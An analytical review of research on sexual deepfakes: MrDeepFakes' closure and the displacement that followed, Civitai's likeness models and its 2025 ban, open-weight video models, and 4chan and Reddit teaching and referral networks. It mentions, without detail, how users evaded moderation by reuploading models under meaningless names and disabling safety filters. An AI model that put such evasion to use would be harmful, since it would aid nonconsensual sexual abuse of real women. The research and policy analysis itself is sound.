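Companies acted twice against the supply of tools while the site was running. In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers, partly for free. Many members relied on it because they could not afford a powerful graphics card. Within weeks some complained of interrupted sessions, and others quickly shared workarounds. Two years later, some users said Colab still worked for them, while others reported errors. Han and colleagues conclude that the ban raised the cost of making deepfakes and may have put off people with less money or skill, but they base this on forum posts and did not measure output. Their charts show the site growing after 2021, so any effect was too small to stop that growth.

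GitHub disabled the DeepFaceLab page in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service. By then the software had been public for years, and at least 13 copies existed on GitHub. Han and colleagues had already finished collecting data, so their study cannot show whether disabling the page had any effect.

### The closure

On May 4, 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found a shutdown notice, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The operators wrote that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss made it impossible to continue. They also said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a successor was fake, as quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

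The operators did not name the provider. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the reason for the shutdown was unknown. The provider may have stored the site's files, which would fit the mention of lost data, but that is a guess.

At least two other things might have contributed. The House had passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, six days before the notice appeared. Legislation had affected the site before, when it stopped serving visitors from Britain in April 2024 after the government there proposed to outlaw making sexual deepfakes. In February 2024, a staff member was asked on the forum about a possible federal ban in the United States and answered that it would be a chance to quit without feeling bad about it.

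Bellingcat (2025), a group that investigates using publicly available information, had also been working with Canadian and Danish news organisations to identify the people behind the site. Bellingcat's founder wrote that the closure seemed related to the investigation because it came soon after reporters asked a suspected operator for comment. The timing fits, but the site had stayed up for another year after a Dutch newspaper contacted the same man in 2024.

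These explanations could all be partly true, since a provider may have left because of the law or the reporters' questions. The site lost a service it needed from another company, and no outsider has established why.

### What happened on other sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025. They treated the House vote and the closure a week later as a single shock and compared the relevant sections with their synthetic versions. They counted posts and "newly active" contributors, who had not posted in the previous two months. The gaps below are averages over the 23 weeks after the vote.

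| Site and section | Counted each week | Gap from the synthetic figure | Rank among groups tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | New posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
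| Website B, fakes | New posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | New posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The raw gaps are hard to compare because the sites differ so much in size. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole period, so its gap is nearly half a typical week's posts. The gap is about a third of a typical week's posts on the 4chan board and about a tenth in Website B's AI section.

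Posts on the 4chan board are a reasonable measure of demand for sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and classed 86.1% as requests for them. Most seemed to be about private people, whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, classmates or colleagues.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity elsewhere rather than suppressing it. They compare this with two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed soon after Congress passed the laws, but within months advertising had grown and more people were visiting sites abroad.

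#### Did MrDeepFakes users cause the increase?

The increase is too large for displaced uploaders alone to explain. Han and colleagues found 1,880 people who had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to more than 2,500 on Website A alone. Some may be the same person counted twice after a long silence, and some may have been among the hundreds of thousands who had forum accounts but had never uploaded. Even so, an implausibly large share of former uploaders would have had to move to Website A to account for the increase. The posting rate also suggests that they weren't the only source. The videos on MrDeepFakes in late 2023 average about 140 for each week of the site's existence, although the rate was higher in later years, and a post on Website A can be just a picture or a link.

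The timing of the increase on Website A is a bigger problem. Its deepfake section accepts only deepfakes of adults who meet a test of fame, so it looks like the most natural of the three sites for MrDeepFakes users to move to. But posting there began to rise above the synthetic figure in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date back to March 16, the deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the gap in posts barely changed, at 763 a week. The after-to-before ratio behind the p-value rose from 79 to 635, which suggests that the real break came nearer to March 16 than to April 28. The closure therefore cannot have started the increase, though it may have helped to sustain it.

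The British deadline may have caused the early rise, or people may have been anticipating the American law, which the Senate had already passed. The study cannot separate these two explanations. It also cannot separate the effects of the House vote and the closure, because they were only a week apart and the data are weekly. Its estimate therefore reflects the combined effect of everything that happened that spring.

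The 4chan data are hard to interpret because the site's April outage ended only three days before the House vote. Posting on the request board and in its synthetic version recovered gradually until about May 19. Posting on the board was below the synthetic figure before the outage and above it afterwards. The vote and the closure may have caused this change, but people looking for deepfakes may also have returned to 4chan sooner than users of its other adult boards, or the outage may have changed which boards people used. 4chan was down for most of the two weeks before the vote, so there is no normal period just before it for comparison. Requests on 4chan also mostly concerned private people, while MrDeepFakes focused on celebrities, so the two sites may have had different users.

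The evidence for displacement is weakest on Website B. Posts in its AI section fell slightly until mid-June, more than a month after MrDeepFakes closed, and then climbed until mid-July. The AI label covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who don't exist. Uploaders choose their own labels, so some of the gain could come from people relabelling their posts, perhaps to avoid the "celebrities" and "fakes" labels once the law was in the news. Posts can carry several labels, so the changes in the three sections can't be added together.

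Another possible explanation for all three sites is that AI image and video tools improved or became cheaper during 2025. That would have increased posting in the sections where people use those tools, but hardly at all in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison. The synthetic control estimates would then include this increase in the effect of the vote and the closure. The sudden break on Website A is harder to explain this way than a slow climb would be, unless a popular new tool came out at about that time.

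The study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro is good evidence that the news of a federal law and the loss of the largest site did not frighten people away from sexual deepfakes in general, because activity rose in most of the sections they measured on these three sites. But they had no weekly data for MrDeepFakes itself, so they could not calculate the net change in activity. They write that all three sites recorded more activity in the study period than MrDeepFakes had in its whole existence. However, their figures for MrDeepFakes were collected by Han and colleagues 18 months before it closed, and Website B exceeds that total only if its "celebrities" and "fakes" posts are counted along with its AI posts.

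#### A law that nobody was enforcing yet

The study did not test how well the Take It Down Act works. Platforms had to start removing reported images in May 2026, more than seven months after the data ended. Individuals faced penalties from May 19, 2025, when the president signed the law, but the American prosecutions described in Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reached guilty pleas or arrests only in 2026. So during the study, people who posted deepfakes knew about the new law but had seen almost nobody punished under it.

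Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking deepfakes down. Website A had no procedure for requesting removal. 4chan had one, but its threads disappear within days, so a post might be gone before a request arrived. The removal duty may therefore make little difference on 4chan, even when enforced. It is more useful on sites that keep images for years, as MrDeepFakes did.

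### What became of the users and the operator

No published study has followed individual MrDeepFakes users to other sites, and weekly totals like those above cannot show where anyone went. Researchers could look for MrDeepFakes usernames on other forums, since Han and colleagues collected the public profiles in 2023. That search could easily miss people who picked a new name, and members often advised each other to use throwaway accounts.

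In September 2025, an Australian court ordered Antonio Rotondo, who had posted prolifically on MrDeepFakes, to pay A$343,500 for publishing deepfakes of prominent Australian women. Australia's online safety regulator brought the case, which did not depend on the site closing.

On May 7, 2025, three days after the notice appeared, Bellingcat and its partners named David Do, a Canadian pharmacist, as a major figure behind MrDeepFakes, after linking him to several online identities going back years. The hospital network that employed him put him on leave, and he reportedly left soon afterwards. That month, a Danish member of parliament asked Denmark's justice minister to seek his extradition, and Dutch politicians made a similar call in August. One of them, Caroline van der Plas, had appeared in deepfakes on the site.

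In June 2026 American authorities seized the domain names of two other sites, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, under the Take It Down Act, according to the security company Malwarebytes. They also alerted prosecutors in Paris to a man in Nice who allegedly ran CFake.com. French police arrested him and seized about $64,000 in cryptocurrency that they described as advertising revenue from his home. The authorities acted more directly here than in the MrDeepFakes case, where an unnamed company ended the service and reporters then exposed the suspected operator.

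French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on CFake.com, showing 14,000 people, more than three times as many as Han and colleagues had identified on MrDeepFakes. CFake.com was still getting four million views a month more than a year after MrDeepFakes closed.

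## Downloadable models of real people on Civitai

Members of MrDeepFakes taught newcomers to make face-swaps themselves. By 2023, someone who wanted fake pictures of a well-known woman could often download a file that a stranger had already trained to reproduce her likeness. Most such files were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that was opened in November 2022 by a venture-backed company rather than a fringe community. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

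The tools for making models of real people appeared within a few months of each other. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022. DreamBooth, which teaches an image model one person's appearance from three to five pictures, followed a month later, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). LoRAs did the same with a small file that was easy to share, and other developers added graphical interfaces.

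Users share image models and generated pictures on Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) draws on records of more than 230,000 models and 40 million images posted there over two years. About 4% of the uploaded models were complete image models, and 94% were add-ons such as LoRAs. Most were unrelated to real people, and half carried the tag "character". The share of images that Civitai rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, though that rating is broad and automatic filters apply it too readily to pictures of women.

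### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Not everyone tagged was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one of the models, but one account had posted 975. Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar total when they classed about 15% of the site's 221,304 add-ons, or roughly 33,000, as copies of particular people.

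The figure of 96% women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight family, from Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. They excluded models with few downloads, read the names and descriptions of the rest, and found 2,083 that copied real people, 2,008 of them women. The sample may not represent all 34,439 models, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai also copied women.

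Nobody knows how many sexual deepfakes people made with those downloads. Someone who downloads a file may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but these tags are little help because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet.

### What the rules covered

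Civitai banned showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context". In practice the ban applied to pictures on the site, not to what a model could produce on a user's own computer. Uploaders broke no rule by advertising a model with pictures of the person clothed, even if they expected customers to use it for pornography. One uploader said a model of a porn actress leaned towards explicit output because of its training pictures.

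Hugging Face had a stricter rule, prohibiting content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people there and think all of them probably broke this rule, because none of the descriptions mentioned consent. A reporter who later read the policy for 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found nothing in it that explicitly forbade such models.

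Civitai could screen uploads when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of children. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites and classed 1,105 models as placing minors in sexual contexts, a category that includes non-photorealistic images. This suggests that Civitai's screening had limits or that other sites screened less.

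### Bounties, credits and card payments

Civitai users pay in "Buzz", a credit that costs $1 per 1,000. Uploaders of "Celebrity" models received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or about $1,500, across nearly 15 million downloads.

In October 2023 the site added bounties, which let a user offer Buzz for a model or picture and reward the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from the following 15 months and found 323 that asked for real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 counted as sexual, but that count is weak evidence of how the winning entries were used. Three in five bounties of all kinds asked for a LoRA, and a LoRA requested with clothed example pictures can still make nude ones.

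Bounties paid $5 to $6 on average and about $27,000 in total. Sums this small probably don't explain why thousands of people uploaded models. Ghosh and colleagues also saw requesters discuss paying extra entrants outside the bounty system. Wang and colleagues found uploaders advertising model-training services on sites that take payments, one of which had recorded over 3,000 payments. Freelancers on mainstream marketplaces also train models of real people to order.

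Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Civitai's notice for such requests warned that only non-sexual images were allowed and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests and on 14 of the 24 sexual ones.

Civitai's income depended on selling Buzz and memberships, so it relied on the companies that process card payments. In April 2025, after pressure from those companies, it stopped uploaders from earning money on real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The card processor decided to leave anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users to buy Buzz or an annual membership before the deadline. It also promised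 to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and to resume card payments the next month. The processor ended its service a day before the deadline.

That same day, May 22, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether or not they were famous or clothed. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and only later cited the new Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act. The Take It Down Act covers images, so it did not oblige Civitai to delete models. Given this and the order of the reasons in the notice, payments probably mattered more than the laws. Civitai gave up this content to get card payments back, which suggests that it didn't expect cryptocurrency to replace them.

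404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, later restricted models of celebrities and pornography for the same reason. Years of reporting on Civitai had not produced such a rule, but payment companies had obtained one within weeks.

### What stayed available after the ban

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. That is more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier, but uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month at the time of that count.

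Volunteers had started copying the models as soon as Civitai hinted at new rules, and the site's grace period for uploaders gave them more time. They organised on Discord, wrote software to move files in batches, and put over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under meaningless names. Neither people browsing Hugging Face nor moderators looking for celebrities' names would have recognised the files, but a separate archive site listed which was which.

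If 5,000 of the 50,000 models survived on Hugging Face, the ban removed at most about nine in ten from easy public reach. People may have kept other copies on their own computers or in places that reporters didn't check. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest audit since the ban. They searched the eight sites for models that openly advertised something the sites' rules restrict, from pornography to copyright infringement, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. One archive site listed 8,318 of them. Civitai had removed 997 of those (12%), but all 997 were still reachable through the archive. Hugging Face hosts much of the archive's content, and 424 accounts there had uploaded the 3,820 files that the team traced. Four in five of the folders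 had a missing or empty description, so moderators have little to alert them to the contents.

Not all of the 997 are models of real people. Only 935 of the 23,947 were, far below the tens of thousands on Civitai before the ban. But the two counts used different methods, so comparing them may overstate the drop. Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify", which would miss a model labelled only with a woman's name.

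The paper also describes a "mass migration" to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. "Copying" is a better word, because everything on the archive is a copy of something hosted elsewhere, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. A few people making a bulk backup would produce the same spike as many developers leaving.

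In a study of models shared on 4chan in early 2026, Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual ones came through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models shared that way at least once, compared with 12% in the audit by Wang and colleagues. The higher figure makes sense for a board whose users want what other sites have banned.

No study has measured whether the ban reduced the number of sexual deepfakes. The study of MrDeepFakes' closure covers the same months, but it cannot separate the ban's effect from the effects of other events that spring.

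Even a perfectly enforced ban on likeness models would protect private people less than it would protect celebrities. The image detector that Cui and colleagues used attributed 36.4% of the celebrity images on 4chan, but 18.2% of the others, to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity LoRAs. Newer video models work from one photograph and don't need a LoRA of the person.

### Which video models people use

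Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. They listed the ten model families on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They searched for each family's name in three general and three sexual Reddit communities, among the models on Civitai and on an archive of the site, and among the videos on Civitai. For each place, they calculated each family's share of the sexual results and its share of the other results.

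| Model family | Reddit posts: general / sexual | Models on Civitai and an archive: other / sexual | Videos on Civitai: other / sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |

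Kamachee and colleagues say that people use all four of these disproportionately for sexual content. The numbers support that best for Wan, the only one with a larger sexual share in every column. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each have a larger sexual share in only one column. Stable Video Diffusion leads on Reddit but is minor on Civitai, perhaps because a Reddit search also returns posts about the similarly named Stable Diffusion. Wan accounts for nearly all videos on Civitai, sexual or not, so its popularity there may have little to do with sex.

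Search results are a rough measure, since a post that mentions a model may not contain a video made with it. They are also only useful here if sexual use in general is a fair proxy for sexual deepfakes. But Cui and colleagues also put Wan first using a quite different method. They ran a detector on frames from videos of real people on 4chan and attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to the next model, Hunyuan.

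People have also used video models to make child sexual abuse imagery. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 total was about 265 times the 2024 total, which implies a small starting number.

### Developers and hosts as the bottleneck

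Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few companies can afford to build a capable video model and a few sites distribute most of the altered versions. Below them are the apps that run the models, many people who adapt the models, and a very large number of users. The researchers call the developers and distribution sites the bottleneck because their decisions affect everyone further down. They conclude that a developer who trains on sexual images, adds no lasting safeguards and releases the model files contributes foreseeably to the abuse, and that a site that hosts the altered versions without moderating them amplifies it.

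Kamachee and colleagues' main historical comparison is between two image models from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April but kept the model on its own computers. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked celebrities' names, checked the output and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes at scale. Four months after DALL-E 2's release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's files. It had trained the model on web data that included pornography, and users could turn off the safety filter. Versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

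The two releases differed in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of openness. Keeping a model closed also helps only if the company uses its control to prevent misuse. Grok is a closed model, yet X users had it undress women in photos in late 2025.

Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, is a better test because it came from the same company and was also released openly. Stability AI had filtered adult content out of its training data. Searches of Civitai for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the second. They returned over 300,000 for SDXL, the 2023 version, although Stability AI did not report how it had treated sexual images in that model's training data.

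These totals exaggerate the effect of the filter, because hardly anyone used version 2 for anything. Civitai had 37,075 sexual add-ons and models for the first generation and 186 for version 2, but the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply that the non-sexual ones also fell, from about 76,000 to under 1,000. For every hundred non-sexual ones, there were 49 sexual ones in the first generation and 20 in version 2, a large drop but much smaller than the 99.5% drop in the raw count. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images, so the filter may also have caused part of its general unpopularity.

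### Whether it is too late

Those users could return to the first generation because they still had it on their computers. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Alibaba cannot recall Wan, so a careful developer next year may only send people back to it. Stability AI banned sexual uses of its models from July 31, 2025, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its own image generator would drop the company's core models, but copies that people had already downloaded kept working.

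Kamachee and colleagues answer that extra effort still deters some people. They cite research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a frustrated pirate can buy the film, while a sexual deepfake has no legal version. They also point out that many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill. But a teenager who uses a nudify app never handles the model, and the app's operator has the skill and motive to keep an old model running.

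Better evidence comes from what users do when a new model appears. Flux came out in August 2024, when Stable Diffusion was already free and had thousands of LoRAs of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai copied real people. If the old models had been good enough, few people would have bothered to make new LoRAs. Each release therefore adds to what abusers can do, and its developer's choices still matter even though nobody can withdraw earlier models.

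Safeguards that still work after a model is released are hard to build. Users can train a model on the kinds of images that were filtered out of its original training data, and most methods for removing an ability from a finished model fail after a little retraining. Kamachee and colleagues cite one newer method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn harmless ones.

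Open-weight models also have benefits: independent researchers can study them, and a few companies don't get to decide who uses the technology. Adults may also want sexual images that harm nobody, and a model that can make those can make sexual deepfakes too. Kamachee and colleagues accept all this and don't propose banning open release. Filtering training data limits what consenting adults can make, but removing a LoRA of a named woman who never agreed to it barely affects researchers and artists. That makes the case for acting against such files on hosting sites unusually easy, though removing them wouldn't affect the general video models.

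Few laws apply to the makers of these models, but an Arkansas law from April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that lacked "reasonable safeguards" and was used to make a deepfake. A court would have trouble finding out what safeguards a video model had. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports for the ten families and found that Alibaba described the filtering of Wan's training data in one sentence. They wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

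## Guides, teachers and referral links on 4chan and Reddit

Civitai deleted its models of real people in May 2025, but anyone who knew how to train a LoRA could still make another. That July, a 4chan user who couldn't find models of two particular women complained that members now had to make new ones privately. Medeiros and colleagues, who paraphrased the complaint, studied how people in that position learn, and from whom.

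Their data cover 165 days, from June 9 to November 21, 2025. On 4chan they collected 813 threads and 282,154 comments from one discussion, which members restart about five times a day, whenever it reaches the site's limit on posts. On Reddit they collected 78,308 posts and comments from six communities about AI-made sexual content, much of it showing fictional characters.

The software that labelled the 4chan comments identified roles, such as teacher or image-maker, more accurately than actions, such as asking or replying. The counts of requests and answers are therefore less reliable than the counts of teachers.

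### What people did in the 4chan thread

More than four in five comments were chat, reactions or reposts. People posted AI-made images in 80,856 comments (28.7%) and taught others in 3,659 (1.3%) by sharing tools, answering requests for them or helping beginners who were stuck. Some comments fell into more than one category.

Teaching comments drew slightly more response than most. Two-thirds of the comments that shared a tool or file got at least one reply, compared with 57% of those that posted images and 42% of those that asked for one. But a beginner with a problem has to reply to whoever is helping, so the extra replies are weak evidence of influence.

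Much of the teaching happens through written guides. Whoever starts a new thread pastes in the same links to them. The software found 811 comments mentioning a guide, almost exactly one per thread, which fits that habit. The guides explained how to train a LoRA, on rented computers if necessary. They also linked to 156 finished LoRAs of 141 famous women, and Medeiros and colleagues found none of a man.

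A guide to making images of celebrities also works for anyone else. When somebody asked about making images of people they knew, another member recommended the usual guide and claimed to have used it to make a LoRA of every girl they knew. Such exchanges were uncommon in this thread, where the software flagged private targets in 1,259 comments, or 0.45%.

Members wanted to make images themselves, and three-quarters of requests for resources were for the tools to do so. Only 284 comments mentioned a commercial nudify product. Of the reactions to links to these products, 30% were negative, while 90% of the reactions to a shared LoRA were positive.

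Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for a finished image (0.4%) got a reply containing an image or file. Across all 26,523 requests, including those for tools and advice, 983 succeeded. If the categories don't overlap much, about one in ten requests for something other than an image succeeded.

The 0.4% is probably too low. The same software labelled 3,625 comments as answers to requests, more than three times the number of requests it counted as met. Some of those answers may have been text only, or several may have gone to one person. The 22.6% that Cui and colleagues found on another 4chan board could be too high, because somebody might have posted a matching image for a different reason, or too low, because face recognition misses unclear pictures.

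Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people whose requests go unmet may learn to make images themselves or pay for a nudify tool. That is plausible, but the researchers could not follow these people because nearly all of them were anonymous. Of the 71 named users who began making images during the study, 66 had first appeared in ordinary chat, so at most five first appeared by requesting an image.

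### Do teachers create new makers?

The team could follow only the 391 people who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted AI-made images, and 101 of them were already doing so when they first appeared. The other 71 started later, and 40 of them (56.3%) had dealt with a teacher before they started. The study's main policy proposal, to disrupt the teachers, is based on these 71 people.

With only 71 people, chance could move that percentage by about 12 points in either direction. The bigger problem is that there is nothing to compare it with, because Medeiros and colleagues don't report how many of the 219 named users who never posted an image had also dealt with a teacher. The table shows how the comparison would change under three hypothetical values for that number. It leaves out the 101 people who were already making images.

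| Non-makers who had dealt with a teacher (invented) | Became makers, among people who had dealt with a teacher | Became makers, among people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 44 of 219 (20%) | 40 of 84 (48%) | 31 of 206 (15%) |
| 123 of 219 (56%) | 40 of 163 (25%) | 31 of 127 (24%) |
| 175 of 219 (80%) | 40 of 215 (19%) | 31 of 75 (41%) |

If only 20% of the non-makers had met a teacher, people who had contact would be three times as likely to start. If 56% had, contact would make no difference, and if 80% had, people who had contact would be less likely to start. The finding that 56.3% of makers had met a teacher is consistent with all three cases.

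The true figure for non-makers is probably low, because teaching comments are scarce and most named users wrote little. Ten people wrote two-thirds of the named comments, and the other 381 averaged about 11 each. This uneven activity could distort the comparison, because frequent commenters are more likely both to encounter a teacher and to post an image at some point, even if the teacher taught them nothing. A fair test would compare makers and non-makers who had written similar numbers of comments.

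Knowing that the contact came first doesn't settle the matter either. In Medeiros and colleagues' example, a member asks a technical question about training a LoRA, receives a guide, and later posts a first image. Somebody who asks that question has already decided to make a LoRA. The teacher may have sped up the work or made it possible, but didn't supply the motive.

Some of the 71 may not have been beginners. The team assumed that anyone already making images in June would appear as a maker from their first comment. But most comments are conversation, and an experienced maker whose first comment in the data was conversation would look like a newcomer.

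Medeiros and colleagues say that 56.3% may be an underestimate because they could not count people who started before June. That makes 71 a minimum for the number who started, but including the missing people could raise or lower the percentage. A better reason to think the study missed some teaching is that people can read a guide without commenting, or ask a question anonymously before they choose a name.

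Teachers may still matter a great deal. In Greenstadt and Dolan-Gavitt's experiment on faked speech, people did much better when someone else picked their tools, and picking tools is a large part of what these guides do. But a regulator cannot work out from the 56.3% figure how many fewer makers there would be if the teachers stopped.

### The summer after Civitai's ban

Mentions of tools and files in the 4chan thread rose in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, and then fell back. Medeiros and colleagues say this may reflect displacement from Civitai to 4chan. The July complaint about having to make LoRAs privately is direct evidence that the ban changed at least one person's behavior. That person still couldn't find two of the files, which is a small sign that the ban worked.

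The timing is weaker evidence. The data start more than two weeks after the ban, so they don't show how often members mentioned tools before it. They also cover only 22 days of June, compared with 31 in July. If the monthly figures are plain totals, a constant daily rate would make July look about 40% higher than June. The missing days can't explain why the numbers fell again after August, so there was probably a real temporary increase of some size.

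Civitai's ban is only one possible cause of the increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posting on 4chan's adult request board was well above their synthetic estimate from late April onwards, after 4chan's outage and around the time MrDeepFakes closed. 4chan may therefore have been gaining users who wanted sexual deepfakes before Civitai acted. New open-weight models also prompt a lot of discussion about tools when they are released.

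The two-month delay is also hard to explain. Volunteers had begun copying Civitai's files before the ban took effect, and 404 Media found thousands of the files on Hugging Face in July. People who had lost their source of LoRAs had reason to look for another in late May and June. They may have used saved copies until they wanted a LoRA of someone new, but that is a guess. A longer archive, with the same count for a 4chan discussion about an unrelated kind of AI image, would help separate these explanations.

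### Makers and their admirers

In November 2025 the community that Medeiros and colleagues were following moved to 4chan's adult request board. Cui and colleagues studied the board early the next year and counted 16,876 requests, three-quarters of them about people who were not celebrities.

Cui and colleagues picked out 61 named users who had each posted at least five sexual deepfakes. Together, these users made about a fifth of everything the team identified, and one of them posted 780 items. Seventeen also gave technical advice, for example on hardware or training LoRAs.

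Cui and colleagues conclude that these makers cultivate their own successors and so ensure that the community survives. They documented people giving advice but did not identify anyone who took it and became a maker. They also conclude that makers increase demand, because requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads. But a new thread by a known maker invites requests, and people may have saved theirs for it or moved them from other threads, so total demand could have stayed the same.

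The makers' power over the requests is clearer. Six of the ten busiest opened threads with rules about whose pictures they would accept. One accepted only private people, not celebrities. Some told requesters to give the woman's name and say how they knew her, which ties the picture to a real identity and involves the requester more deeply.

Some makers seem to keep working for money, using their free images as a portfolio and giving contact details for paid commissions on Discord or Telegram. Others appear to do it for recognition. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, analysed 7,616 English-language 4chan posts from December 2025 to early March 2026. "Wizard" or "wiz", the board's admiring name for a maker, came up 777 times. Requesters also addressed makers as "Boss" or "Master" and offered "praise and adoration" in return for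 images.

In the same posts, some writers justified the abuse by arguing that a woman who shares pictures of herself has agreed to whatever happens to them, and others said she deserved it. One person asked for images of a woman and her daughter to get back at the woman's husband. Oehmig sees a community that treats the abuse as a skill worth applauding, and the quoted posts support that view.

She found the posts by searching for words such as "deepfake", so the 38% that contained the language of a request is a share of posts already about the subject, not of all 4chan posts. She also worked from text alone, so she couldn't always tell whether a post was about a real woman or a cartoon character.

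Oehmig describes 4chan as a starting point from which users move to private apps. She bases this on 318 posts that mentioned the messaging app Kik, 271 that mentioned Discord and 32 that mentioned Telegram. These mentions don't show which way users moved, because someone who already runs a Discord group might come to 4chan to recruit for it. Medeiros and colleagues have better evidence of movement to private apps. Long-standing members of the thread they followed wrote 8% of its comments but a third of those that mentioned one encrypted messaging app. Some of these members said they kept their more extreme images for private groups there, and one said this was because US law doesn't technically cover them.

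### Referral links on Reddit

Medeiros and colleagues found that 3,683 posts and comments from the six Reddit communities, 4.7% of the total, named at least one commercial nudify tool. The share ranged from 2.4% in the largest community to 41.5% in one of the small ones. Only one of the 3,683 contained the word "consent".

Two-thirds of these posts and comments (2,456) contained a referral link. Of the 1,543 users who named a tool, 1,021 (also about two-thirds) posted a referral link at least once. More than a quarter of the 1,543 promoted several tools, and one promoted 11.

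Few promoters kept posting referral links. The average promoter did so 2.4 times, and even the ten busiest did so on fewer than 15 days. The ten busiest got hardly any replies, while the ten who drew the most replies posted only about three times each and averaged 45 replies a post.

Many of those replies came from other promoters. Of the 2,091 replies to the ten most popular referral posts, 49% contained links to nudify tools. One advertisement for a Telegram bot, posted in July, collected about 380 more referral links in its comments and was still attracting them in November. The researchers suspect that bots posted some of these links. In other threads, promoters agreed to click one another's links so that both would earn credits.

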